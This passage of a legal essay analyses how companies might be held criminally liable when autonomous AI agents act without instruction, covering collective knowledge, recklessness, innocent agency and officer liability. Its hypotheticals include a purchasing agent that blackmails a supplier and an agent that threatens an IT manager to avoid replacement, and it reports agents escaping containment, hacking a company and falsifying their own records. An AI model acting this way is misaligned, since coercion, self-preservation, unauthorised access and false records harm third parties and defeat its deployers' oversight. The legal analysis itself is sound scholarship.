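Lawyers still argue about which ground mattered. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, write that the First Circuit seems to have relied on Murphy's own state of mind, which would make this an ordinary case of respondeat superior. They work for Covington & Burling, a law firm that defends companies. Their reading is plausible, but Murphy's acquittal counts against it. Bownes also held that the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether such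 suspicious withdrawals had to be reported. The verdict does not show which ground the jurors chose.

Wilful blindness is a third idea, easily confused with these two. A defendant who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) summarises the U.S. Supreme Court's test from a 2011 patent case, which requires that the fact be highly probable and that the defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An indifferent company also fails to find out, so to prove wilful blindness prosecutors need evidence that somebody at the company decided not to.

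### How far later courts have followed

Massachusetts has done the most to define the limits of the doctrine. *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (Justice Cowin, 2010) concerned Julia McCauley, a nursing-home resident with dementia who was supposed to wear a bracelet that locked the front doors when she approached them. An administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to tidy the treatment sheets and deleted the order for the bracelet, and the nurses who checked the sheets did not notice. On a short-staffed night, a substitute nurse relied on the sheet and did not look for the bracelet. In the morning McCauley went out through the front doors in her wheelchair, fell down eight steps and died of her injuries.

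Prosecutors charged the company, but no employee, with involuntary manslaughter, which requires recklessness. They planned to add together what the staff had known and done, but the state's highest court unanimously refused to allow it. Cowin wrote that adding up several people's negligence does not make it recklessness, and that a company has a given mental state only if at least one employee who acted, or failed to act, had it. WBUR's *Mass. High Court* (2010) quotes Ben Robbins of the New England Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the company. He said the prosecution's theory would have brought the consequences of a conviction "where nobody has committed a crime".

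Cowin distinguished the bank's case because the mental element there was essentially just knowledge. A year later, the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2011) built a rule on that distinction. Prosecutors may add up employees' knowledge if the crime requires only knowledge and did not exist under judge-made common law before a statute created it.

That case began with a locomotive leaking diesel in a railyard. Four linked railway companies had to tell the state within two hours about any spill of ten gallons or more. None of them did, and an anonymous caller reported the leak after about seventeen hours. The jurors recorded on the verdict slips that they had relied on collective knowledge, so these convictions, unlike the bank's, clearly rest on the doctrine. The judge fined each company $125,000, including a surcharge. But the case was a weak test of the doctrine, because one employee had told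 a dispatcher that hundreds of gallons had spilled, and a vice-president had heard an estimate of 100 gallons.

A later Massachusetts case is closer to the problem of AI agents. A cleaner named Fernando Roland allegedly took two women's passports and made them do his work for Martins Maintenance, a commercial cleaning company, while he kept most of the pay. His supervisors each saw part of this. One supervisor met one of the women three times, knew she was using another person's name, and told her to work under someone else's name. Another suspected that Roland was sending substitutes but did nothing because his superiors only wanted the buildings cleaned. Time records showed Roland starting work in two places at once at least fourteen times.

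Judge Blake (2022), in *Commonwealth v. Martins Maintenance, Inc*, held that the company was not vicariously liable for forcing the women to work, because Roland had no authority to engage other people on its behalf. But the statute also punishes anyone who knowingly profits from forced labour, and on that charge the grand jury could add up what the supervisors and managers knew, and could infer knowledge from deliberate blindness. The ruling decided only that there was enough evidence to charge the company, which takes much less than a conviction. The company, which also faced charges of underpaying workers, later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a $20,000 fine and more than $42,000 in restitution, according to Fall River Reporter's *Rhode Island and Massachusetts cleaning company sentenced over forced labor*.

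A company can be guilty of knowingly profiting without sharing the wrongdoer's intention, which avoids one of the main obstacles in the purchasing case. But the profit must come from someone else's crime, and here Roland had committed one. If an AI agent had forced the women to work, with no guilty human behind it, the company could have argued that there was no crime to profit from.

A federal appeals court in Washington has been less willing to pool knowledge, even where the law requires only knowledge. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and promised that it had no conflicts of interest. It was also working for companies with a stake in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that makes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money liable for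 triple damages. The trial judge told the jury to combine all the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". SAIC lost and faced a judgment of about $6.5 million.

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), Judge Tatel set aside the finding of liability under the False Claims Act and ordered a new trial. Under the jury instruction on collective knowledge, the jury could have found that SAIC acted knowingly even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflict of interest, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Congress had defined "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and meant to exclude honest mistakes and ordinary negligence.

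Tatel also answered the argument that companies will divide up information to avoid liability. If the government proves that a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, that may itself show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The Fourth Circuit took a similar middle position. According to Nyquist and colleagues, it refused to combine pieces of "innocent" knowledge, but it also refused to require that a single employee both know the truth and sign the false certificate. Such a requirement would let companies set up offices that signed certificates and knew nothing.

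### Why facts add up and intentions do not

Facts known to different employees can together imply a further fact. If the operations team knows that an AI agent can read the company's mail archive, and the safety team knows that the agent uses private information as leverage, it follows that the agent may use the archive's contents as leverage. An intention can't be inferred by combining facts in this way, because it is an aim that somebody has to adopt. The manufacturer's staff could collectively know everything about the affair, the mailbox and the agent's behavior, and still all be horrified by the threat.

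Federal courts have mostly kept to this distinction. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 1990 case, *LBS Bank*, in which the court accepted that employees' knowledge adds up but said that specific intent does not. The judge in the case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric also kept to the distinction at trial, telling the jury that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In an earlier ruling, in 2015, the judge had let the charges stand even though prosecutors had told a grand jury that the company could wilfully break pipeline safety rules through the actions of all its employees.

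According to Nyquist and colleagues, in all the older cases behind the 2015 ruling, the company had a specific regulatory duty to do something, "wilful" meant something less than an intent to break the law, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard rather than a slip. The bank's case also fits this pattern fairly well, but extortion does not, because it is a crime of doing something rather than failing to file a report.

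*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) criticizes the collective knowledge doctrine for treating a company as if it had always added up the information its employees hold. Diamantis gives the example of someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and is asked whether they have at least five dollars. They have all the information they need, but most people don't know that the answer is no until they add up the amounts. In Diamantis's view, the law moves between two extremes. Respondeat superior treats scattered information as no knowledge at all, while collective knowledge risks treating every scrap of it as knowledge. Under collective knowledge, prosecutors can then charge a company with a crime that requires knowledge when it was merely negligent with its information.

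This is the objection the bank raised about its communications network, and it is a strong one. The Model Penal Code ranks knowledge two steps above negligence. A company whose departments don't share information may be badly run, but that is much less culpable than going ahead while aware of the facts. But if a company could never be held to know more than its best-informed employee, it would have a reason to keep its employees ill-informed. In theory, Tatel's approach deals with both problems by reserving liability for companies that arrange or recklessly tolerate their own ignorance. In practice, prosecutors may find it hard to distinguish a company that arranged its ignorance from one that is just disorganised.

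The Justice Department has also become more cautious. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in June 2025 that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct and not on collective knowledge theories. In December 2025, he and the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti allowed for exceptions. Nyquist and colleagues point out that a later administration could change the policy in time to prosecute today's conduct, and that state prosecutors need not follow it. While the policy lasts, it makes a federal prosecution over an AI agent's uninstructed threat less likely, because there may be no individual to charge.

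### Four warnings at the manufacturer

Suppose that four people at the manufacturer each learned something in the month before the purchasing agent emailed the sales manager:

- An engineer on the safety team ran a red-team test, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In 4 of 100 simulated negotiations, the AI agent threatened to reveal something private about a supplier.
- A technician in operations received a monitoring alert about a draft email that mentioned a supplier's divorce. The agent had deleted the draft, so he closed the alert.
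- A clerk in procurement took a complaint from another supplier, who said the manufacturer's "buyer" seemed to know a lot about his family. She apologised and filed it.
- A company lawyer read the developer's published report while reviewing the contract. It warned that the model sometimes used private information as leverage when it was behind on a target.

None of them told the others, and the purchasing director knew none of it. Each could reasonably have thought that the matter was minor or that someone else was dealing with it.

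Together, the four pieces show that the manufacturer knew of a serious risk. The model had a known tendency, the manufacturer's own AI agent had shown it in testing, and the agent had come close to acting on it in real work and may already have done so. They do not show that the manufacturer was practically certain this sales manager would be threatened, which is what knowledge requires. But if real negotiations were like the tests and independent of one another, the chance of at least one threat in 100 negotiations would be about 98%. A prosecutor could argue that the manufacturer, as a whole, was practically certain that somebody would be threatened. The defence would answer that red-team tests are designed to provoke failures, so the real rate was probably much lower.

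The defence would also check when and how each person learned what they knew. Knowledge counts only if employees gained it in the course of their work and before the email was sent. The developer's warning counts because the lawyer read it. A public report that nobody at the manufacturer opened, like most of the experimental findings described earlier, shows at most what the staff should have known.

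Whether the total is enough depends on the offence.

| Type of offence | Example | Is the total enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report a known fact | The diesel spill | Yes in Massachusetts, if the crime requires only knowledge |
| Wilfully failing to report | The bank's cash reports | No; the prosecution also needs a wilful employee or flagrant indifference |
| Knowingly profiting from a crime | Forced labour in Massachusetts | Yes for the knowledge, but someone must have committed the crime |
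| Knowingly making a false claim for federal money | SAIC | No, under Tatel's ruling, without deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
| Causing harm recklessly | Manslaughter in Massachusetts | No; one employee must have been reckless |
| Acting with intent or purpose | Extortion, criminal coercion | No |

The purchasing agent's email falls in the last row. The four warnings make the manufacturer look bad, and they would help a supplier who sued it for negligence, but they don't turn the email into extortion.

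Massachusetts has rejected adding up employees' knowledge to prove recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk and disregard of it. A prosecutor might argue that the combined knowledge shows awareness and that leaving the AI agent connected to the mailbox shows disregard. The argument has some logic, but nobody can consciously disregard a warning that only another department has. If one person had received all four warnings, the prosecutor would not need the doctrine and could ask whether that person was reckless.

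Wilful blindness would be relevant if the purchasing director had heard that the test results were worrying and told the safety team not to send them to her. A court could then treat her as knowing what they contained, and ordinary respondeat superior would attribute that knowledge to the manufacturer. But knowing of a risk would not show that she wanted anyone to be threatened.

### Information that only the AI agent holds

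The purchasing agent had more information than any of the four employees. It had read the emails about the affair, and its logs might show that weeks earlier it had considered using them. If no human opened those logs, did the manufacturer know what was in them?

*Bank of New England* does not settle whether a company knows what its AI agent has recorded, because the jury instruction concerned what employees know. A court that accepted the idea of the employed algorithm could treat the agent's information as an employee's. Brady, who regards an AI system as part of the company, would also count that information. Diamantis, who had complained in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) that courts have no real theory of how a company can have a guilty mind, makes a more general argument in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). It draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued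 that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind. As Perrier explains the legal version, a company's servers, databases and algorithms are parts of its mind, so the company knows what they contain.

The comparison works best for records that a company regularly uses, such as a customer database, because a person who relies on a notebook looks things up in it. Nobody at the manufacturer looked anything up in the agent's logs, and some of the entries might have been wrong. Perrier notes that language models make things up, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records during the attack on Hugging Face.

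A more basic difficulty is that an AI agent making a threat always has the information that it is doing so. If the deployer is treated as knowing everything the agent holds, then it knew about every uninstructed threat. The deployer would in effect be strictly liable, however carefully it tested and monitored the agent. A court could avoid this by counting only information that was in the logs long enough before the threat for a person to find it and act. It might then count an entry written three weeks before the threat, but would not count one written a second before.

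The agent's threat to the IT manager raises a further problem because the agent makes it to avoid being replaced. In civil cases, courts do not treat a company as knowing about a fraud that its agent commits against it. In the Martins case, the company tried to use this "faithless agent" rule, and Blake answered that its supervisors knew enough and had not been faithless. A manufacturer whose AI agent was secretly working to stop its own replacement would have a better argument, at least if no employee had seen the signs. The rule would not help with the price threat, because the agent makes that threat in the manufacturer's interest.

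### Measuring what a company could find out

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis proposes a middle way between counting none of a company's scattered information as knowledge and counting all of it. Courts would consider, on a sliding scale, effort (what it would cost the company to manage the information) and obviousness (how well similar companies would have done with the same information). He wants the test to give companies of every size a reason to process information to a sensible extent, without pushing them into wasteful compliance.

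Connecting the four warnings would have taken little effort, since a shared list of incidents involving the purchasing agent would have brought most of them together. Obviousness would depend on what other manufacturers do. This one looks as if it knew if most of them keep such a list, and less guilty if hardly any do. That second result is uncomfortable because a whole industry could stay ignorant together, and AI agents are new enough that good habits may not have formed yet. The test also seems open to Diamantis's own criticism of the present law, because asking what a company could have worked out with little effort, and what its peers would have noticed, sounds very much like asking whether it was negligent.

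Perrier tries to turn a similar idea into a number. A company's knowledge of a fact depends on how quickly and reliably it can establish that fact with the people and systems it has. Each method of finding out gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) ÷ (1 + T/τ)

In this formula, a is the chance that the search misses or misidentifies the relevant documents, b is the chance that an AI model misstates what they say, and c is the chance that the final check goes wrong. T is the expected time the method takes, and τ is a reference time that sets what counts as quick. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which would vary with the legal standard and the stakes.

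Suppose the manufacturer could have an AI model search the purchasing agent's sent mail for threats in two minutes, with error rates of 5%, 3% and 2%. With a reference time of one hour, the score is about 0.87. If the only method were to have a clerk spend 400 hours reading the mail, the score would be about 0.0025, even if the clerk made no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.8, the manufacturer "knows" about earlier threats in the first case but not in the second.

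Perrier then matches the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable search and got the answer. It has constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known, if it did not run a good search that was available. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a search that took little effort and was almost certain to be right, and reckless if it relied on a method that it knew was unreliable. These categories help organise evidence, but constructive knowledge is not enough for most crimes that require knowledge. Tatel rejected pooling employees' knowledge in SAIC's case because it amounted to a loose form of constructive knowledge.

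The numbers are also less objective than they look, because they depend on the reference time chosen. If it is two minutes instead of an hour in the example, the score falls from 0.87 to 0.45, and the manufacturer no longer counts as knowing. Perrier leaves the thresholds to future research. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads a veiled threat when summarising an email may well misread it again when checking the summary. Finally, a search that wrongly flags 2% of 50,000 harmless emails produces 1,000 false alarms, and no one would ordinarily say that the company knew about a real threat among them.

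Perrier's small test compared two imaginary companies, one with a keyword search and the other with an AI search, on four questions about 62 invented documents. Some of the documents used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing, which a keyword search would probably miss. The search times were simulated. The test illustrates how better tools could raise a company's score, but it provides no evidence of how well the method would work on a real company's records or in front of a judge. It also suggests that a company that buys a better search tool exposes itself to more liability, which gives it some reason not to buy one.

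A search also finds only what someone thinks to look for. After the email to the sales manager, a prosecutor can easily name the search that would have revealed the agent's earlier plans. Before the email, the manufacturer could have searched its records for thousands of things and had no particular reason to check whether its software was considering blackmail. The score is more convincing when the company already knew from a warning what to look for. If the purchasing director had seen the red-team result and then cancelled a two-minute search of the agent's mail, a jury could find, without a formula, that she had chosen not to know.

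## Recklessness, negligence and the liability of officers

If someone at a company did something culpable, a prosecutor doesn't need to attribute an AI agent's fault to the company or add up what its employees knew. At the manufacturer, someone decided to release the purchasing agent, connect it to the mail archive and let it write to suppliers unsupervised. A prosecutor could charge that person, as well as the company, for those decisions.

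Prosecutors have already charged individuals over the behaviour of autonomous machines. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how, after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver, who had not been watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Los Angeles, a driver who had engaged his Tesla's Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. But although the law has long punished people who kill or endanger others through carelessness, it has very few offences of careless coercion.

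### A deployer who tested and one who did not

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligence means failing to notice one. The U.S. Supreme Court has called recklessness a "deliberate decision to endanger another" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*). Ordinary carelessness may be enough for a victim to win damages but not for a conviction.

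Suppose the purchasing director herself read the red-team report of threats in 4 of 100 simulated negotiations, but connected the agent to the mailbox anyway because she had a savings target to meet. She looks reckless. She knew about the risk, and a jury could easily call it substantial, since the agent would conduct hundreds of negotiations. The risk would also be hard to justify, because she could have withheld the old emails or had someone read the agent's messages before they went out.

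She would have a much better defence if she had removed the personal emails, added a filter for threats and repeated the test without seeing any. A clean run of 100 tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is about 3.7%, barely below the 4% she started with. But recklessness depends on what she was aware of and whether running the remaining risk was justified. A director who takes sensible precautions and honestly believes they have worked is not ignoring the danger.

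A second manufacturer's purchasing director bought the same AI agent, ran no tests and read nothing about it. He was not reckless, because he was unaware of the risk, unless he suspected a problem and deliberately avoided finding out. He may have been negligent, since warnings about AI agents and private emails had been public since 2025. The prosecution would still have to show a gross departure from proper care, which is difficult if most purchasing departments don't test their software either. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that if AI agents hack more often, such breaches could become easier to call foreseeable in civil suits. The same reasoning would help a prosecutor prove negligence.

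Neither director intended a threat, which may be enough to clear both. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (republished by Mondaq), Peterson and Nolette (2025) give the example of a struggling hospital that tells its AI billing agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts using false billing codes to get more money from the government. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and they conclude that the hospital's staff were at worst negligent, which does not meet that standard.

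The hospital example resembles the second manufacturer, because nobody there had any warning. It does not cover a manager who had seen the agent invent codes in a test. Such a manager would be reckless, but recklessness is not enough either for a crime that requires knowledge and wilfulness. The first purchasing director has the same defence against a charge of extortion. The Model Penal Code has a general offence of recklessly endangering another person, but it covers only danger of death or serious bodily injury, so it does not apply to a threat to reveal an affair, which endangers a marriage and perhaps a career.

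### What the threat cases require

American courts have looked most closely at careless speakers in cases about threats of violence. Section 875(c), which is in the same section as the interstate extortion offence, punishes anyone who sends across state lines a threat to injure a person. It doesn't specify a mental element. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the provision in *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015). Anthony Elonis had posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife, his co-workers and others, often with a disclaimer that they were fictitious. The trial judge let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats.

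The Court reversed his conviction because this was a negligence standard. The prosecution had to show that he meant to threaten someone or knew that readers would see a threat. The Court left open whether recklessness would be enough. Even if the second manufacturer's AI agent had threatened violence, the director's negligence would therefore not be enough for a conviction under this section.

The U.S. Supreme Court partly answered the open question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including some about her dying. Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he understood how threatening the messages were. The Court held that the First Amendment requires proof of some awareness, but that recklessness is enough. The state must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that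 others would view his communications as threatening violence. The Court reasoned that requiring purpose or knowledge would make threats harder to prosecute and add little protection for free speech.

*Counterman* sets a constitutional minimum mental state for punishing threats of violence, but legislatures can require more. Congress did so in section 875(d), which expressly requires an intent to extort, so *Counterman* does not make the purchasing director guilty of extortion. The case would matter more if the AI agent had written that the sales manager would get hurt, and if recklessness were enough for the state's threat offence. The Model Penal Code's offence of terroristic threats, for example, covers someone who threatens a violent crime in reckless disregard of the risk of causing terror. If the director had seen the AI agent threaten violence in tests, she would probably have the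 necessary state of mind.

But the purchasing director may not be the person who made the threat. According to the extract in Indiana Courts' *Elonis v. U.S* (2015), both sides in the case agreed that the defendant must know he is transmitting a communication. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* similarly describes a reckless speaker as someone who knows that others could regard "his statements" as threatening violence. The director made no statement and didn't know that the email existed.

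A prosecutor could reply that the deployer knew the AI agent would send emails in the company's name, so she knowingly transmitted them all and was reckless about what they contained. That argument is reasonable, but it would extend *Counterman* from people who are reckless about their own words to people who are reckless about words they never saw. Justice Sotomayor already thought the U.S. Supreme Court had gone too far. In her separate opinion, she wrote that threatening someone has traditionally been an intentional act, and she worried about prison for people whose words were unintentionally threatening. Convicting a deployer who said nothing would depart even further from that tradition.

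### Acting through an innocent agent

The doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone can be convicted of a crime committed through a blameless person, could connect the director to the email. In the English case of *Cogan and Leak* (1976), which Krook discusses, a man got a drunken friend to have sex with his wife against her will. The Court of Appeal quashed the friend's conviction because the friend may have believed she consented, but upheld the husband's because he knew she did not.

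Mukherjee and Chang call an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent, since it can do sophisticated things but cannot be guilty. But the doctrine also requires a guilty person who acts through the agent, and there isn't one here. The federal version punishes someone who "willfully causes" another to commit the act, and the purchasing director did not mean to cause a threat.

The Model Penal Code's slightly wider version applies to someone who has the mental state the offence requires and causes an innocent person to commit the act. Extortion requires intent, so the purchasing director is still not guilty of it. But for a threat offence that requires only recklessness, her recklessness might be enough, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that she made the statement herself. The defence would argue that software is not a "person", and that giving an AI agent access to email is not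 the same as causing it to threaten someone. The first argument would, oddly, make a deployer safer from liability when using software than when using a child.

In the first of Krook's five scenarios, a user asks for money and gets a pyramid scheme. The others include users who want a crime committed and users nobody can identify. Someone is clearly liable in only one of the 20 outcomes. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine nobody is liable. Krook chose the scenarios, so these numbers don't measure how often real crimes would go unpunished.

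In the pyramid scheme example, Krook lists the user's mental element as "None" and the user's liability as "No". But a user who had been warned might still be liable. When discussing users who deliberately get around a model's safeguards, Krook suggests that internal tests or red-teaming might show that the developer was reckless. The same evidence could count against a deployer who had read it. For offences that accept recklessness, the user's liability in the pyramid scheme example should therefore be listed as "depends on knowledge".

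Krook also points out that the common law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act. It makes an exception for someone with power to control the offender, such as a car owner who sits beside a dangerous driver and does nothing. Krook thinks a developer is not in the car owner's position when someone else is using its model. A deployer that can read its AI agent's emails and switch it off at any time is much closer to that position. But the car owner was liable for assisting a human driver, who could commit an offence herself, and the purchasing director has no such offender to assist.

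Foreseeing a crime doesn't make someone a party to it in England either. Krook relies on a 1985 decision under which a person who joined in one crime was liable for a further crime that he foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intention. The red-team report might help persuade a jury that the purchasing director wanted the threats, but the prosecution would still have to prove that she did.

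### Officers who could have prevented the offence

Company officers can be convicted of some American offences without proof of intent, recklessness or even negligence. The rule began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although the prosecution had not shown that he knew about the shipments. The Court reasoned that Congress had placed the risk on people in a "responsible relation" to a public danger because consumers could not protect themselves.

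*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about both. A later inspection in Baltimore still found evidence of rodents. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but the Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $50 on each of five counts. The Court held that officers had to look for violations, correct them and set up measures to prevent them. After the problems in Philadelphia, Park had reason to know that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

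The Court recognised a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent or correct the violation, because the law does not require the impossible. Once an officer produces evidence that he was powerless, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he could have prevented or corrected the violation.

A chief executive who heard about one threat by the company's AI agent and left the same team to deal with it would be in a position quite like Park's. But the rule applies to public-welfare offences, which regulate things like food and drugs and usually carry light penalties. Extortion is a traditional crime with a sentence of up to twenty years. When the U.S. Supreme Court refused to convict Elonis for negligence, it quoted the phrase "awareness of some wrongdoing" from *Dotterweich* itself to describe what criminal law normally requires. A court would therefore be very unlikely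 to convict an officer of extortion just because she was in charge.

Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could extend the rule to AI agents. They also note constitutional limits, citing a 1999 federal appeals decision holding that a mere "responsible relation" does not justify imprisonment without personal blame. These limits are not entirely settled. In 2016 the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg company whose products had spread salmonella, although neither had admitted knowing about the contamination.

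If a legislature did extend the rule, officers would often struggle to prove that they were powerless. The purchasing director couldn't retrain the model, but she could have denied it access to the mail archive. The defence would be more plausible for an officer whose AI agent broke out of well-designed isolation. Even then, the prosecution would ask who could have stopped the agent's work after an earlier escape.

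### Whether hacking law reaches careless testing

The intrusions of summer 2026 have started a similar debate about computer crime. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute that also covers extortion by computer. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act when an AI agent breaks in without direct human instruction.

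Two former federal officials disagree in Eric Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, points to the words "knowingly" and "intentionally" in the Act. He thinks it would be a "pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks, and that an AI agent's intention would be hard to attribute to them.

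The wording of the Act mostly favours Raj. One of its offences mentions recklessness, but it covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. A company that carelessly lets an AI agent escape has not intentionally accessed anyone's computer, unless a court treats the agent's access as the company's.

Even if recklessness were enough, prosecutors might struggle to prove it. The legal news site Above the Law compares OpenAI's exercise to a crash test with the brakes removed. OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, as other companies do, and tried to keep the models contained. The site concludes that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness. This seems right for a first, unexpected escape, but trying to contain a model is a weaker excuse once a company knows that its containment has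 failed before. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, whom Tucker also quotes, compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. Such an owner knows that the tiger could hurt someone, even without intending it to.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is closer to the usual definition of knowledge, and the first purchasing director's test results would not prove knowledge.

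British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 already punishes recklessness about damage to a computer, but only if the person knows their act is unauthorised.

Even a successful recklessness theory would be of little use in prosecuting coercion. It might make a deployer liable when its AI agent breaks into a supplier's mail server, but the separate offence of extortion by computer would still require an intent to extort.

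### Using an AI agent's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang accept that the law should look for human fault, and propose finding it through a method they call "operational agency". The method treats three features of an AI system as evidence about the people who built and used it. The system's goals are evidence of what they intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A court would then draw a graph of the humans, companies and AI systems involved, and weigh each one's influence on the harm.

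The purchasing agent's goal was to cut costs and did not encourage threats. Mukherjee and Chang would probably treat that goal as a sign of carelessness at most, since they say even an instruction to maximise user engagement "at all costs" might indicate recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent. If the agent's logs showed that it had considered using the affair, they would be evidence that the manufacturer could have foreseen the threat. The lack of any check on outgoing emails would count as poor care. Mukherjee and Chang insist this is not strict liability, because nobody is at fault for behaviour that was truly unforeseeable and was not made possible by weak safeguards.

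This is a sensible way to organise evidence of negligence, but it is less suited to crimes that require awareness. Mukherjee and Chang would judge users by the risks that were "known or knowable", and would treat developers as knowing the risks flagged in their systems' logs. The difference between known and knowable is crucial for recklessness, because it separates the purchasing director who read the test results from the one who never ran a test. Mukherjee and Chang also rely on the collective knowledge doctrine to support inferring intent from an AI system's goals, although federal courts have mostly refused to use that doctrine to prove intent.

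None of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies is a criminal prosecution. The closest is the government's civil antitrust case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that the company had designed the software to replace competition with coordination, so the design was evidence of what people at the company intended. A deployer that rents a general-purpose model has designed very little. Mukherjee and Chang concede that it may be hard to trace new, unexpected behaviour to particular design choices.

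Gervais and Nay (2026) would go further. In *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that intent in law has never simply described someone's state of mind, and that courts regularly infer it, impute it or even invent it to serve a purpose. Courts do infer intent from conduct, but normally from the conduct of the person they are judging. The purchasing director's conduct suggests that she wanted savings and took a bad risk to get them, not that she wanted to blackmail the sales manager.

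Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that companies might escape liability by using AI if liability still depends on intention, so they prefer objective standards such as negligence. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a German research project, would keep criminal punishment for humans who fail to give an AI agent a mechanism for obeying the law, or who carelessly delegate to it. A legislature would have to create a crime of careless delegation, but it could apply to both purchasing directors and would condemn them for what they actually did, which was to release an unsafe AI agent.

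## Statutes that punish a company for failing to prevent harm

A crime of careless delegation to an AI agent would be new, but several countries already punish companies for poor precautions by convicting them of failing to prevent an offence by someone working for them, even if no director knew about it. England has some of the most detailed offences of this kind, which grew out of dissatisfaction with an older rule that made large companies very hard to convict. A recent proposal for AI systems copies the structure of the English offences.

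### The directing mind and the senior manager

Under the identification doctrine, a company has only the state of mind of its most senior people. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, calls this the "identification principle" in *Corporate criminal liability*.

The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the manager had not noticed that the reduced packets had run out. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the mistake was "another person's". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person and cleared the company. Lord Morris's reason was that "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others" (quoted in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, Solicitors Journal).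 *Anti-Corruption 2025* (Kay, Paton-Philip and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test as whether someone exercises the company's powers or merely acts as its servant or agent.

If a human buyer had blackmailed the sales manager, an American manufacturer would be guilty under respondeat superior, but an English one would not be guilty under the identification doctrine because a buyer is too junior. In practice the doctrine covered only board members, according to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May. Critics objected that this especially protected large companies, which delegate most decisions to people below the board.

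The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) set out options for reform, and Parliament then widened corporate criminal liability in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. From December 2023, a company was also guilty of certain economic crimes, including theft and false accounting but not blackmail, if a senior manager committed them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaces this rule with one that covers every criminal offence, including blackmail.

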